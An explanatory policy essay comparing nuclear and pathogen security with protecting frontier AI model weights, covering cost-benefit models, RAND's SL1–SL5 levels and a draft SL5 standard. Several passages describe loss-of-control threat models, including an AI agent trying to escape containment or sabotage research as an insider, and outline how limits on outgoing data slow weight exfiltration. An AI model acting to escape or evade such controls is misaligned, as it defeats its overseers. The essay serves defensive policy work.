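Averaging losses over many years makes sense for a company that loses $1 billion in a breach, because it can learn from the mistake and do better next time. Averaging is harder to justify for a permanent loss such as extinction, which can happen only once. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law favours precaution in such cases over weighing costs against benefits. It responds to writers such as McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, on the grounds that the benefits are certain and the risks are not. A precautionary approach can still take account of money by choosing the cheapest measures that reach a given level of safety. It relaxes the requirement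 that measures be worth their cost, but they still have to work.

Economists can include extinction in the sum if they are willing to put a price on lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per head. What a country should actually spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's rough version,

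s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where *s* is the share of GDP to spend. Effectiveness means how much the risk falls, in percent, when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 for that, a 1% risk, and a value of life equal to 180 years of average consumption. The product is 1.8%, so spending about that share of GDP could be worthwhile even with no concern for future generations.

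Jones's full model gives a much higher figure for its main case, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes that the chance of extinction in that decade is 1%, that money can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best share falls to 8.3% if the chance of extinction is 0.5%, and to zero if it is about 0.24%. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.05% a decade, so the best share in Jones's model would be zero. The AI specialists' 3% is nearly 0.4% a decade, which would justify spending about 5% of GDP.

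How much to spend depends heavily on whose forecast of the risk is used, and just as much on guesses about how effective the spending would be. Jones found that spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The model counts only extinction. Adding catastrophes that most people survive would raise the spending, especially under the superforecasters' estimates, because they thought such catastrophes much more likely than extinction.

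*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches the more dramatic result that a society putting the danger at 1%, the very low end of expert opinion, should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. The paper compares a future with risky AI to one where society gives up a share of its consumption and AI is certain to go well, so it effectively assumes that security works perfectly. The 10% measures how much that safety would be worth, and a government would need to know what the money would buy before using the figure as a budget. Both calculations also cover every way to reduce the danger, including research on making AI systems reliable, so security would get only part of the money.

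Attackers also adapt to defences, whereas the basic model assumes the threat stays the same whatever the company does. Thieves look for the easiest target, so if one AI developer makes its weights very hard to steal, a foreign intelligence service may steal a similar model from a competitor instead, leaving the world hardly safer. A more valuable model also attracts more effort from attackers, so greater danger can make a given defence less effective. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extends the basic model to attackers who choose how much to invest.

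Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) study when to spend on security in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. In their version of the model, security becomes less effective as technology changes, and each attack makes another more likely for a while, as happens after somebody discovers a new software flaw. A defender who adjusts spending to recent attacks does significantly better than one with a fixed budget. However, the attackers in their model do not react to whether earlier attacks succeeded, and real attackers surely do. No version of the Gordon-Loeb model covers an AI agent trying to escape the system meant to contain it.

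### How strictly do countries guard dangerous pathogens?

Danger alone does not decide how strictly people guard things. The most dangerous pathogens have less protection than nuclear weapons, though an outbreak could kill more people than one warhead. A 100-kiloton warhead might kill 500,000 people in a large, crowded city. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million, and smallpox killed a far larger share of the people it infected. Laboratories that work with dangerous viruses are usually part of a university, a hospital or a public health agency. In the United States, they have to register, keep inventories, lock up their samples and accept inspections, and the FBI checks the people who handle the most dangerous agents. Nuclear weapons sites have all of that plus heavily armed guards who train to fight off an assault.

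Much of this difference is reasonable. Most dangerous pathogens exist in nature, so people can get them without stealing from a laboratory. Anthrax bacteria live in soil in many countries, and Ebola spreads from animals to people every few years. Guarding every laboratory sample would do little to keep such organisms from a determined group, just as it would do little to guard model weights that are already public. Pathogens, unlike nuclear warheads, also have an everyday use in research on tests, vaccines and treatments that save lives, and strict rules would drive some scientists away from that work.

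Guarding laboratories is much more effective when they are the only source of a pathogen. Smallpox no longer circulates, and the World Health Organization allows only two sites to keep the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, spending on security at those sites is justified because it closes off most of the ways to get the virus. Another way remains, since in 2018 Canadian scientists described how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by post. As more people learn to do this, guarding the stored smallpox samples offers less protection.

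The reason to think the light protection is an error is that laboratories bear so little of the harm they could cause. Suppose, to use an invented number, that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an accident or theft at some laboratory starts a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19. That is 700 expected deaths a year, or a loss of $7 billion at the American value of $10 million a life, and most of it would fall on people with no connection to the laboratory. A university has little reason to spend money on preventing such a loss unless a government makes it. Insiders are also a danger. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist with authorised access at an army laboratory.

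The light protection therefore looks sound for organisms that anyone could find outdoors, but mistaken for viruses that exist only in freezers or that scientists have made more contagious. The equivalent for AI would be to concentrate on protecting the weights of new frontier models, which so far exist only on their developers' computers, and to spend little on guarding models when anyone can download equally capable ones. The level of protection would then depend on how much a theft would add to what attackers already have.

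Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also prefer pathogens to bombs as a model. They suggest that developers of advanced AI should carry out risk assessments in secure facilities before releasing a model, much as scientists must for research that makes viruses more dangerous. They admit that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, has no agency to carry out inspections or enforce it. A regime modelled on pathogens would be cheaper and easier to agree on than one modelled on warheads, but it would have the same weakness.

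### Six differences that decide whether security works

Nuclear security relies on properties of warheads and fissile material that AI may not share. The table compares the two technologies on the properties that matter most for security.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier models | Effect on security for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A thief has to carry the object away | A thief can copy the weights and leave the original | Nobody can take the weights back after a theft |
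| Detectability | Large plants, radiation and test explosions | Visible data centres, but invisible use of them | Cheating is harder to notice |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Control is possible, but leakier |
| Civilian value | None for a warhead, some for nuclear power | Very large and widely spread | Every restriction costs more |
| Number of holders | Nine states | Many companies, and everyone for open-weight models | The least careful holder matters most |
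| Ability to act by itself | None | Growing, as agents improve | Defenders also have to watch the system |

Because an AI model can be copied, almost all of the benefit of securing it comes from preventing the first theft. Copying affects this timing more than the amount of security needed. Nuclear guards can see that a stolen warhead is missing and can hope to recover it. Klyman and Piliero point out that moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders is also fairly easy to notice. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is visibly missing, and anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. A defence that stops nine thieves out of ten is very useful for warheads, because the tenth gets only one bomb, but it is much less useful for a model, because the tenth thief can give copies to everybody.

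Outsiders have been able to detect nuclear progress even when a state tried to hide it. After the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, though some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it, as Iskander Rehman recounts in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. He expects no equivalent of those filters for AI. Analysts can see a large data centre from space and estimate its electricity use, but they can't tell from this whether it is training a dangerous model or serving advertisements. If nobody can check whether a rule is being followed, it will mainly restrict those who are honest.

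The similarity in scarce inputs is more disputed. Klyman and Piliero think it is the one important similarity, because both technologies need physical things that few can make, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. But chips don't give off radiation, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer of them. A bomb needs a minimum quantity of plutonium, which better design can reduce only so far.

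Klyman and Piliero also describe a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear technology, and say that nothing like it exists for AI. They are right about AI, since a model that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. But they make the nuclear line sound firmer than it is. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is done by the time the uranium is ready for a power station. Nuclear controls impose little burden because few people need the technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas over a billion people use AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its irreversible risks, but with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on the economy. A security regime based only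 on the nuclear comparison would ignore most of the harm it could do to the economy.

In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. Frontier AI has many more holders, and most are private. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that participants in an expert discussion drew the same contrast, since states developed nuclear technology and controlled it tightly from the start. Who owns the models is a separate question from how many places a thief could try, though some people think the contrast shows that AI can't stay in private hands. If each of five developers has a 2% chance a year of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. Eliminating the risk at four of them would still leave a 2% chance.

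Rehman thinks the deepest difference is that AI can act. Nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through locks, chains of command and treaties, because a warhead can't try to escape. With AI, the defenders also have to control a system that might outwit them, so the danger could come from inside a perfectly guarded building. Preventing misuse is mainly a matter of keeping outsiders from getting in, but more guards at the gate do nothing to prevent loss of control, where the main task is to keep the system from getting out.

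Most of these differences make nuclear methods less effective or more expensive for AI, so they weaken the argument even for someone who is sure that AI is the greater danger. But copying and the agents' ability to act are reasons to protect the developer's own computers more strictly than a warhead of equal danger, because one failure there may be permanent.

### Critics of the comparison

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University go further and think the nuclear comparison misleads governments. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. For AI, the nearest equivalent is chips, and smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips to China.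 Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to eventually make their own. They think export controls can provide a temporary advantage but can't stop the technology from spreading.

They add that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. An old AI model gives little advantage, since the advantage comes from having a better model than a rival. This is true of commercial and military competition, but less true of misuse. A model that can guide a beginner through making a virus will still be able to do so in ten years, when everyone else has moved on to better models.

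Horowitz and Kahn also play down the danger. AI may help a country to get weapons of mass destruction, they say, but so does having more people with physics PhDs, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. The comparison is weak because training a physicist takes years and produces one person, who may refuse to help, while a company can run a million copies of a model at once. When they wrote in June 2025, they could reasonably say it was uncertain whether the threat from such knowledge was real. The trials and hacking tests since then have made the threat harder to dismiss, though they do not show that anyone could carry out a whole attack.

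Instead of a nuclear-style agency, Horowitz and Kahn recommend building on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things that many people use. This approach can be strict. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, and a similar rule would be a large change for AI developers. Most of Horowitz and Kahn's argument is about limiting who can build AI, so it has little bearing on whether a company that already has a dangerous model should protect it from thieves.

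In *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack say they think AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. They are less worried about a single sudden disaster than about disruption that spreads through connected systems, such as disinformation that destroys trust and social media that drives people apart. They fear that treating AI as a bomb will bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race.

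If they are right about the harms, guarding model weights would miss much of the problem, because the disruption comes from ordinary, permitted use. But a nuclear winter begins when somebody launches warheads, and the surest way to prevent that cascade of harm is still to prevent the launch. A pandemic that starts with a stolen model would also be a cascade. Their analogy is therefore a good reason to prepare for slow and indirect damage, but a weaker argument against guarding the weights.

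Klyman and Piliero, who wrote the other essay, expect that it will be nearly impossible to keep powerful models from spreading once they exist, and want governments to agree on how to use them. China and the United States could not stop each other from developing cyberweapons, for example, but in 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to use them to steal business secrets. Klyman and Piliero want a similar promise about AI and influence operations. Such agreements can restrain governments that have something to lose, but the kind of group that worries Gates, a small one that wants to start a pandemic, won't sign one.

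Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, favour resilience over restricting AI. Resilience means making society better able to withstand attacks, whoever has the technology. They argue that harmful requests to a model often look the same as harmless ones, because a fraudulent email may look exactly like ordinary marketing until someone sends it. They therefore see better defences outside the model, such as email filters, faster repair of software flaws and checks on people who order DNA. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

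Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, offers a way to combine restriction with resilience in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when that ability is cheap and widespread. Governments and companies would use this time to prepare. She considers this strategy more realistic and less authoritarian than keeping the ability from everyone else for good, which would require governments to monitor more and more ordinary computers as costs fall. Anthropic followed the same logic when it let selected organisations check their software with Claude Mythos Preview first.

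A buffer still needs security, though for a limited time. If the first dangerous model would have had no equal for a year, but a spy steals it and posts it online after one month, defenders lose eleven months of preparation. How much that matters depends on what they could have done in that time. Software companies can repair many flaws in eleven months. Stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment against an unknown virus takes longer, and it is hard to say what preparation would help against an AI system that has escaped human control. The case for relying on resilience is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, weaker for pandemics, and weakest for loss of control.

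In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025), a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. She replies to critics who reject the comparison because the two technologies differ. She accepts most of the differences but finds that these works rarely depend on a close similarity. Some use concepts such as deterrence to describe how competition over AI works. Others use nuclear history to identify mistakes to avoid, and for that purpose it is useful to learn that a policy that succeeded for uranium would fail for software. Others use the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered international control of a technology before.

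In one of the studies she describes, Stafford and colleagues modelled a race to develop a risky technology and found that investing in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to use immature systems sooner. Similarly, drivers may go faster when they have better brakes. The effect could be small in practice, but it means that a safety measure might not reduce the expected loss even if it works as intended.

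Hatz's selection makes the comparison look somewhat more useful than it may be. She included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so her 43 works mostly leave out authors who considered the comparison and gave up on it. Her reply still defends the study of nuclear history convincingly. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AI needs nuclear-grade security, because she says that transferring a policy directly from one field to the other would require a close similarity.

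The most optimistic works in her review concern safety rules within a single country, and they draw more on nuclear power stations than on weapons. Nuclear power regulators require an operator to show that a plant's risk is below a set limit before running it. A government could apply the same rule to AI without deciding whether AI is more dangerous than a nuclear weapon, but it would need a reliable way to measure AI's risk, which nobody has yet.

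## Guarding against theft: warheads, fissile material and model weights

A nuclear guard force mainly has to stop armed intruders or a dishonest employee from carrying something away, while an AI developer has to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying model weights, perhaps without anyone entering the building. The nuclear methods that limit what one employee can do are useful against both kinds of theft, but armed guards can't stop a remote hacker.

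### How the United States guards warheads and fissile material

The Air Force and the Navy guard the warheads on their bases. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, guards the sites that build warheads or store the material for them. These sites include the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles warheads and takes them apart, and the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium. The strictest security rules start at about 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

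Security planners begin with an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The Department of Energy keeps its version secret, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees private companies that handle bomb-grade material, publishes an outline of its version. The attackers it describes have military skills and are willing to kill or be killed. They work in one or more teams, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an employee. After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Energy assumed a much larger attacking force and had to strengthen its sites to match.

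A site then has to detect the attackers, delay them and respond in time. Sensors and cameras along the fences raise the alarm, walls and vaults slow the intruders down, and armed guards have to reach them before they reach the material. Suppose a thief needs eight minutes from the first alarm to get into a vault and the guards need five minutes to arrive. They have three minutes to spare, so a guard who spends four minutes wondering whether the alarm is false has already lost. Planners often summarise a site's protection as

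effectiveness = chance of intercepting the attackers × chance of defeating them

If those chances are 95% and 90%, the site stops about 86% of attacks. Hiring more guards mostly raises the second number, so it achieves little where the alarms are unreliable. To estimate both numbers, sites stage mock attacks in which a trained team fights the guards using weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets.

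Fences do not stop an employee who takes home a few grams at a time, so sites also rely on material accounting. Staff weigh and measure the material, seal containers and compare the results with the books. This works very well for warheads, which staff can count, but less well for material in powders, liquids and pipes. The American plutonium accounts for 1944 to 2009 show 2.4 tonnes more than anyone could find, enough for several hundred bombs. The government attributes the gap mainly to measurement errors and poor early records.

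Everyone who works with this material needs a security clearance. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and talk to people who know them. Automatic checks of official records continue afterwards. Employees in the most sensitive jobs also have yearly medical and psychological assessments and random drug and alcohol tests. The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a warhead or enough material for a bomb, and both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If one cleared employee in 1,000 were willing to steal, only one random pair in a million would consist of two thieves, but the real protection is weaker because thieves can look for each other.

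The NNSA budgeted about $1 billion for physical security in 2024, roughly a twentieth of what it spends on weapons work. Congress provided $20.4 billion for weapons work in 2026, plus $3.9 billion from a separate law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The Department of Energy also budgets $160 million a year for security at its Idaho site, which does nuclear research and builds no warheads. A separate account funds some of the department's other security work. It received $1.17 billion in 2026 but also pays for environmental, health and safety programmes, according to the department's *Other Defense Activities FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. There is no public total for the whole country, because the Air Force and the Navy spread the cost of guarding warheads across many parts of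 their budgets.

Most of the Department of Energy's security staff protect physical things. Even at its 13 science laboratories, the department plans to pay for nearly 550 physical security staff and 170 cybersecurity staff in 2027. An AI developer would probably need the opposite ratio.

### The break-in at Y-12

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences around the building where Y-12 stores its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and hit the wall with hammers. They had no training and no weapons, and were far weaker than the attackers the site was supposed to stop.

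The sensors went off, but the guards were used to frequent false alarms, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. The department's inspector general described "troubling displays of ineptitude". The activists never got inside, and the thick walls and the guards there would probably have stopped them from taking any uranium. But security still failed, despite expensive equipment and a large armed force, because people had learned to ignore the alarms. Teams that monitor computer networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because their software flags far more odd events than anyone can examine.

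### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) worked out how to protect model weights by starting from the attackers, as the nuclear planners had. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed raids, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. The vast majority of the methods have already worked somewhere, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

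The result was a scale of five security levels. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary good practice, such as access controls, regular updates and a second step at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, tests by outside experts |
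| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption even while the weights are in use, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers |

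RAND also recommends several independent layers of security in case one fails, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

SL2 does not cover insiders, although the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A developer below SL3 may therefore be vulnerable to insider theft, which nuclear sites guard against with clearances and the two-person rule. The level a developer needs also depends on who might steal the weights. SL3 is meant to stop a terrorist group from stealing them directly, but it might not stop a state from stealing them and then losing control of its copy.

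Defences that "usually" work can still fail. RAND's definition of SL4 refers to states that can carry out such operations more than 100 times a year. If ten a year are aimed at one developer, whose defences stop 99% of such operations, the chance of at least one success is nearly 10% a year.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

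### What SL5 would require

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security specialists from AI developers, data centre companies and government, published a draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research, because that developer's models would be exceptionally valuable to a rival state.

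This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. It adapts ten families of controls from a catalogue that American government agencies use. Two are about staff, two about suppliers, one about buildings, and five about computers and networks.

A developer would train, study and run an SL5 model on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas that each occupy a single site. Only code that has passed tests and carries a cryptographic signature could run in an enclave. Researchers would experiment in the wider network and send requests to the model in the enclave, because they could not work interactively inside it as programmers normally do.

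As a last safeguard, the hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave. The right limit depends on the model. For example, if the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second, a thief using the whole connection would need 185 days to get them out. A connection 10,000 times faster, which is ordinary in a data centre, would take less than half an hour. A thief who accepted a slightly worse copy might compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which would cut the 185 days to 46. The limit would still allow about 20,000 words of text a second, enough for many researchers but far too little for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

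The buildings would follow the American rules for rooms where officials handle the most secret intelligence. They would normally have no windows, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. Staff would enter through double doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind them. Computers give off faint radio signals that spies can sometimes read, so metal enclosures around the machines that process the weights would have to cut those signals to a ten-billionth of their power.

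Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the government's security clearance form, and the company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they also report their travel, and people at the fifth accept restrictions on where they work after they leave. Only people at the fifth level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times.

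The two-person requirement is almost the same as at a nuclear site, but the vetting is weaker because companies can check only the records private employers may lawfully see. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether such vetting is good enough against a foreign intelligence service. They suggest developers may need classified government contracts or a new law.

The main reason to start early is that chip makers need years to design the protections SL5 requires, and they have to do so before production begins. At SL5, an AI chip has to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it or has physical access to the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection. The task force wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

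Even if everything arrives on time, the draft leaves some problems unsolved. Training data could contain material that sabotages a model, and nobody can reliably detect it when the attacker is skilled. The draft requires two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites, but leaves open whether even that would keep out a leading state. Large transfers between enclaves would therefore have to travel on encrypted drives, and companies that train one model across several data centres at once might have to stop doing so.

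The draft also treats a model that tries to escape or sabotage research as a kind of insider. Isolation and limits on outgoing data should help against such a model, but this version includes no measures specifically for it.

### A smaller design and an official draft

RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes something easier, an SL5 data center that only runs finished models. Data would enter and leave through one-way links, so a connection that brings questions in could not carry weights out. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the design of the most important components does what it should.

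According to RAND, such centres are possible with existing technology. That is much more optimistic than the 2024 verdict, but researchers could not train or freely modify models in these centres, the software would stay fixed, and outside connections would be limited. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer would still have to protect the weights during training, before they reached the secure building.

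The American government's own work is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft divides a data centre's computer systems into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and describes the threats to each. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' questions and the model's answers, continuously checking every user and device, and requiring human approval for critical steps such as releasing a model to the public. They also count AI agents as insiders, because agents can act autonomously.

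The draft doesn't cover buildings, guards, staff vetting or suppliers, which NIST plans to deal with separately. It sets no security levels and is not binding. But the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts, and this one could too. More specific standards may follow. The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop in July listed talks on both the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

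AI needs its own security standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews the most widely used security standards and concludes that they were not written with AI training in mind. For example, developers periodically save copies of a model during training so they can recover from a crash. Each copy is worth stealing, but existing standards contain too little guidance on protecting them.

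### How secure the leading developers are

RAND never meant its levels as a certificate, and no public audit gives a level for any leading developer in 2026. The best available evidence is a May 2025 talk, *Security*, in which Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought perhaps a few had started on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart works with these companies, but this was an informal judgement, and she stressed that they don't publish such information.

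Anthropic says the protections it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in the same month include two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data. They were meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary employees, and the company did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targets it. That corresponds roughly to SL3. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, says Google DeepMind was then planning for only SL2, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths.

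Nobody appears to have reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, accepts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an outside report from 2025 that found neither the data centres nor the developers could keep weights from state-level thieves.

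Developers may have improved their security since then, but attackers have improved too. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a company can drop a level without changing its defences. If AI gives a criminal gang the hacking skills of a state agency, defences that once met SL3 no longer do. Models' hacking abilities improved steeply during 2026, which makes the 2025 estimates less reassuring than they were.

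### What moving up would cost

The only public cost figure for SL5, the highest level, is Nevo's rough estimate that full-scale facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". He proposes that the government own them and start with small pilots that only run models. There is no public estimate of what a company would pay to move from SL2 to SL3 or from SL3 to SL4.

Tens of billions of dollars is many times what the NNSA spends each year on physical security, but the AI industry could afford it. American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS based on interviews and other input from 21 experts. The report also argues that building security in from the start is cheaper than adding it later, so every data centre built without it makes SL5 more expensive.

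Putting AI data centres at sites that already have guards might save some of the cost of guarding them. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) ranked Pantex, the plant that assembles American warheads, among the best of 22 possible locations for large AI data centres. RAND judged the sites on electricity, not security.

The larger cost may be slower research. If a developer spent $50 billion a year on research and SL5 made that research 10% less productive (both numbers are invented), the loss would be $5 billion a year, about five times what the NNSA spends on physical security. No one has published a measurement of the slowdown, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about it. Some insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impossible.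 They disagreed just as much about limits on outgoing data, which some considered cheap and very effective and others considered useless and very disruptive.

Thiergart doubts that AI companies could simply copy government practice. Dividing information into compartments, so that each employee sees only a small part of the work, would in her view reduce productivity far too much. Government clearances take too long, and a large share of the technical staff are not American citizens. Moving the engineers to a remote site next to the data centre would be extremely hard, because none of them want to live in the desert. The Manhattan Project did move its scientists to the desert, but that was during a world war, and they couldn't leave for a competitor.

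The rules would also affect employees' private lives. Nuclear workers accept psychological assessments and random drug tests as part of the job, whereas most AI researchers joined ordinary technology companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that protecting research ideas as well as weights would add restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. No one has estimated how many researchers would resign over such rules.

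Some of these burdens should shrink as AI models do more of the research inside isolated networks, because less of the work will depend on people who have to give up their phones and report their holidays. Competition is harder to get around. Nevo argues that if only one developer invests heavily in security, it falls behind its rivals, so a rule for every leading developer would be easier to bear than a promise by one of them.

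### Why weights are harder to guard than plutonium

Plutonium and model weights both take up little space. Four kilograms of plutonium, about enough for a bomb, would fit in a coffee cup, and a drive that holds several terabytes is smaller than a stick of chewing gum. But somebody has to carry the plutonium out through a gate, where a detector can pick up its radiation. A hacker in another country can try to steal the weights, fail, and try again the next day with little risk of arrest.

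Material accounting has no real equivalent for weights, because nothing is missing after a theft. A developer instead has to log every time a person or program reads the file and spot any unauthorized access. That is harder when there are many legitimate copies, and a developer loads the weights onto many machines to serve customers and saves more copies during training. Outsiders may not hear about a break-in even when the company notices it. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not tell any authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

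Stolen hacking software shows what can happen after a theft. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the National Security Agency, one of the best-protected organisations in the world. The agency still had its own copy, but that did not help the victims of WannaCry, an attack in which other people used one of the tools within weeks to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

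Model weights are also vulnerable while in use. Plutonium can help deter an enemy for decades while locked in a vault, but a model has to run to earn money. To answer a customer's question, a computer has to load the weights, which have traditionally been unencrypted during processing. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted outside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next important step, but in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use.

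The SL5 draft avoids the problem by cutting the model off from the internet altogether. A company could still use its strongest model for its own research, but it couldn't sell online access to the model from the same network. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether developers could serve customers at all at SL5. Nuclear-grade isolation could therefore cost a company most of the model's revenue.

Size is the only property of model weights that favours the defender. IAPS describes weights as "uniquely defensible assets" because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. A slow connection can delay the theft of weights for months, but not the theft of an important research idea, which may take only a few lines of code.

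A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

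Limits on each account would not have helped much, because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary busy customer could easily reach. A cap on outgoing data would not have worked either. At 1,000 words each, all 16 million answers would pass through the one-megabit connection in about nine days, compared with 185 days for the weights.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, gives a rival less than theft does because it doesn't provide a working copy of the original that can be run with the safeguards removed. The rival still needs its own chips and a decent model to start from, and the result may imitate the original well on some tasks and badly on others. But a partial copy is enough for some purposes, and nuclear security has no equivalent problem because fissile material can't be copied.

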